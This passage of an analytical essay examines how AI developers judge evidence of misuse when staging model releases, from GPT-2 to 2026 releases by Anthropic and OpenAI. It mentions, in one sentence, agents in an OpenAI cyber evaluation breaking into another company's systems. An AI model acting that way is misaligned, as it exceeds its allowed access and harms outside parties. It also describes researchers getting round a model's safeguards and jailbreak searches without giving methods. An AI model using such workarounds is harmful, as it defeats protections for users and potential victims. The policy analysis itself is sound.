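None of these arguments depends on whether anybody had misused GPT-2. Eckersley and Clark were defending a procedure, which could be good even if the monitoring was poor. But a later developer who followed OpenAI's example could copy its weaknesses too. They could look for misuse for eleven weeks, find none and treat the next release as safe, even with a model that could do much more damage.

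Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University proposed in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that neutral bodies handle early access to foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to many tasks. In 2019 OpenAI chose its partners, generated the stories for the Cornell surveys, read the forums and decided whether it had seen enough. A neutral body with no model of its own to publish could have kept the threshold for release confidential and judged whether OpenAI had met it.

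### Who has to produce the evidence

People who disagree about publishing weights may agree on what the evidence shows but not on who has to supply more of it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask for evidence of marginal risk, the harm open models add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. They reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse, including phishing and biological weapons, and found that existing research was not enough to measure marginal risk.

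By this standard, finding no misuse of GPT-2 does little to settle whether to release it, and finding some would not have settled much either. If a seller used GPT-2 to write fake reviews that he would otherwise have produced with Spinbot, the model added no harm. An investigator would have to show that people did more damage with GPT-2 than they would have done without it, which is very hard to do from forum posts.

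The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar position in its 2024 report on models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions but did not rule out future ones, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks. OpenAI had suggested in February 2019 that governments monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically. A government is sometimes better placed to do this than a developer. The Medicaid comments, for example, were already in a federal agency's files.

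The precautionary reply is that missing evidence should count against publishing when the possible harm is severe. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that the risks of publishing the weights of some highly capable near-future models might be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They were not writing about models like GPT-2.

Much of this disagreement is about the limit *t*. If publishing brings a benefit *B* and misuse would cause a harm *H*, publishing is worthwhile on average only if the probability of misuse is below *B*/*H*. The limit is 10% if the harm is ten times as great as the benefit, and 1% if it is a hundred times as great. To lower a prior of 30% to 1%, a null result would have to come from monitoring with a sensitivity of about 0.98, which nobody could get from reading forums. For spam and fake reviews, the limit is much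 higher, so OpenAI's weak evidence mattered less. A person could therefore approve of the GPT-2 release and still reject the same reasoning for a model that helps people attack power grids.

OpenAI took another approach when it next published the weights of language models, in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI's staff fine-tuned one of the models, gpt-oss, before release to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk, and went only slightly beyond other open models. This test does not rely on misusers posting anything, but it does rely on OpenAI's staff being at least as good at fine-tuning as the people they worry about.

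In June 2026 Anthropic used both kinds of argument, four weeks apart. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) warns that within six to twelve months many other companies will probably have models as good at hacking as Anthropic's, and could release them without safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses a marginal-risk argument to defend Anthropic's own model after Amazon researchers had got around its safeguards. The researchers had got the model to write code demonstrating one software flaw, and Anthropic reports that all eight other models it tested, from three companies, could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the test was the right one for the purpose, and other researchers could repeat it on the publicly available models.

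### Claude Mythos, a tiered release in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company widened access to them in steps, much as OpenAI had published GPT-2 in steps. The models run on servers rather than users' own computers, and the steps differ mostly in who may use a model and for what.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Reason Anthropic gave |
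|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software | Defenders get time to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar models |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in fields such as power, water and healthcare | An attack on their software could be catastrophic, and rival models are coming |
| 9 June | The public, through Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards | The safeguards are now robust enough |
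| 21 August | Business customers, through a tool that scans their code | Users receive only set outputs, such as suggested patches, which lowers the risk |

Anthropic did not give a lack of observed misuse as a reason in its announcements of 2 June, 9 June or 21 August. Instead, it had said in April that it would release models of this class to the public once it had developed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. This condition is closer to a threshold than anything OpenAI published in 2019, but it has no number in it. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built such safeguards. On 9 June it announced that its own were good enough. Outsiders could not tell from the condition alone whether Anthropic had finished the work that week or had judged the same safeguards more generously once a launch was close.

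The evidence for the safeguards included a null result. Outsiders paid by Anthropic spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. Unlike the forum reading in 2019, this search has a denominator, the hours spent. If those hours were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours of similar effort, which is not very reassuring for a model that many skilled people want to break. Anthropic also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. It expected some jailbreaks always to exist, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough for it to notice the people using them.

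Anthropic could hope to notice them because, since June, it has required 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class, including traffic that reaches them through other companies' services. It deletes the data afterwards in almost all cases. The records let the company connect requests that look harmless individually, at least if they fall within the same month. However, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page for a later version, eligible security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic store none of their data may keep that agreement for now. Anthropic would have no stored requests from those customers to search afterwards, so a finding of no misuse would mean less.

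Anthropic also showed that it could withdraw access. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government learned of the Amazon researchers' method and ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version for partners. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It trained a new classifier to screen requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

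If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same, this was largely a false alarm. Users, including defenders, lost access to the model for 19 days. But the government could risk acting on weak evidence because it could reverse the order later. With GPT-2, the only thing anyone could still stop was the next release. Suspension also has limits, since it does not take back code that users have already received.

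OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in the same summer is closer to its approach in 2019. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) justifies the release mainly by the model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Monitors can also stop a task while it is running. Earlier in the summer, agents in one of OpenAI's own cyber evaluations had broken into another company's systems. Although Astra was not involved, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. This was the kind of alarm OpenAI had described in August 2019, in which a problem with one model delays the next.

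OpenAI also used monitoring to decide when to release Astra's full cyber abilities more widely. It gave them first to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. It would watch how the model performed among them and widen access once it was confident of having "the right calibration" (Fortune, 2026). This time OpenAI could watch the use itself, but it had picked testers who were very unlikely to misuse the model, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how later users would behave. The testers are a better source on whether the safeguards block legitimate security work, because they do that work all day and will notice when it is blocked.
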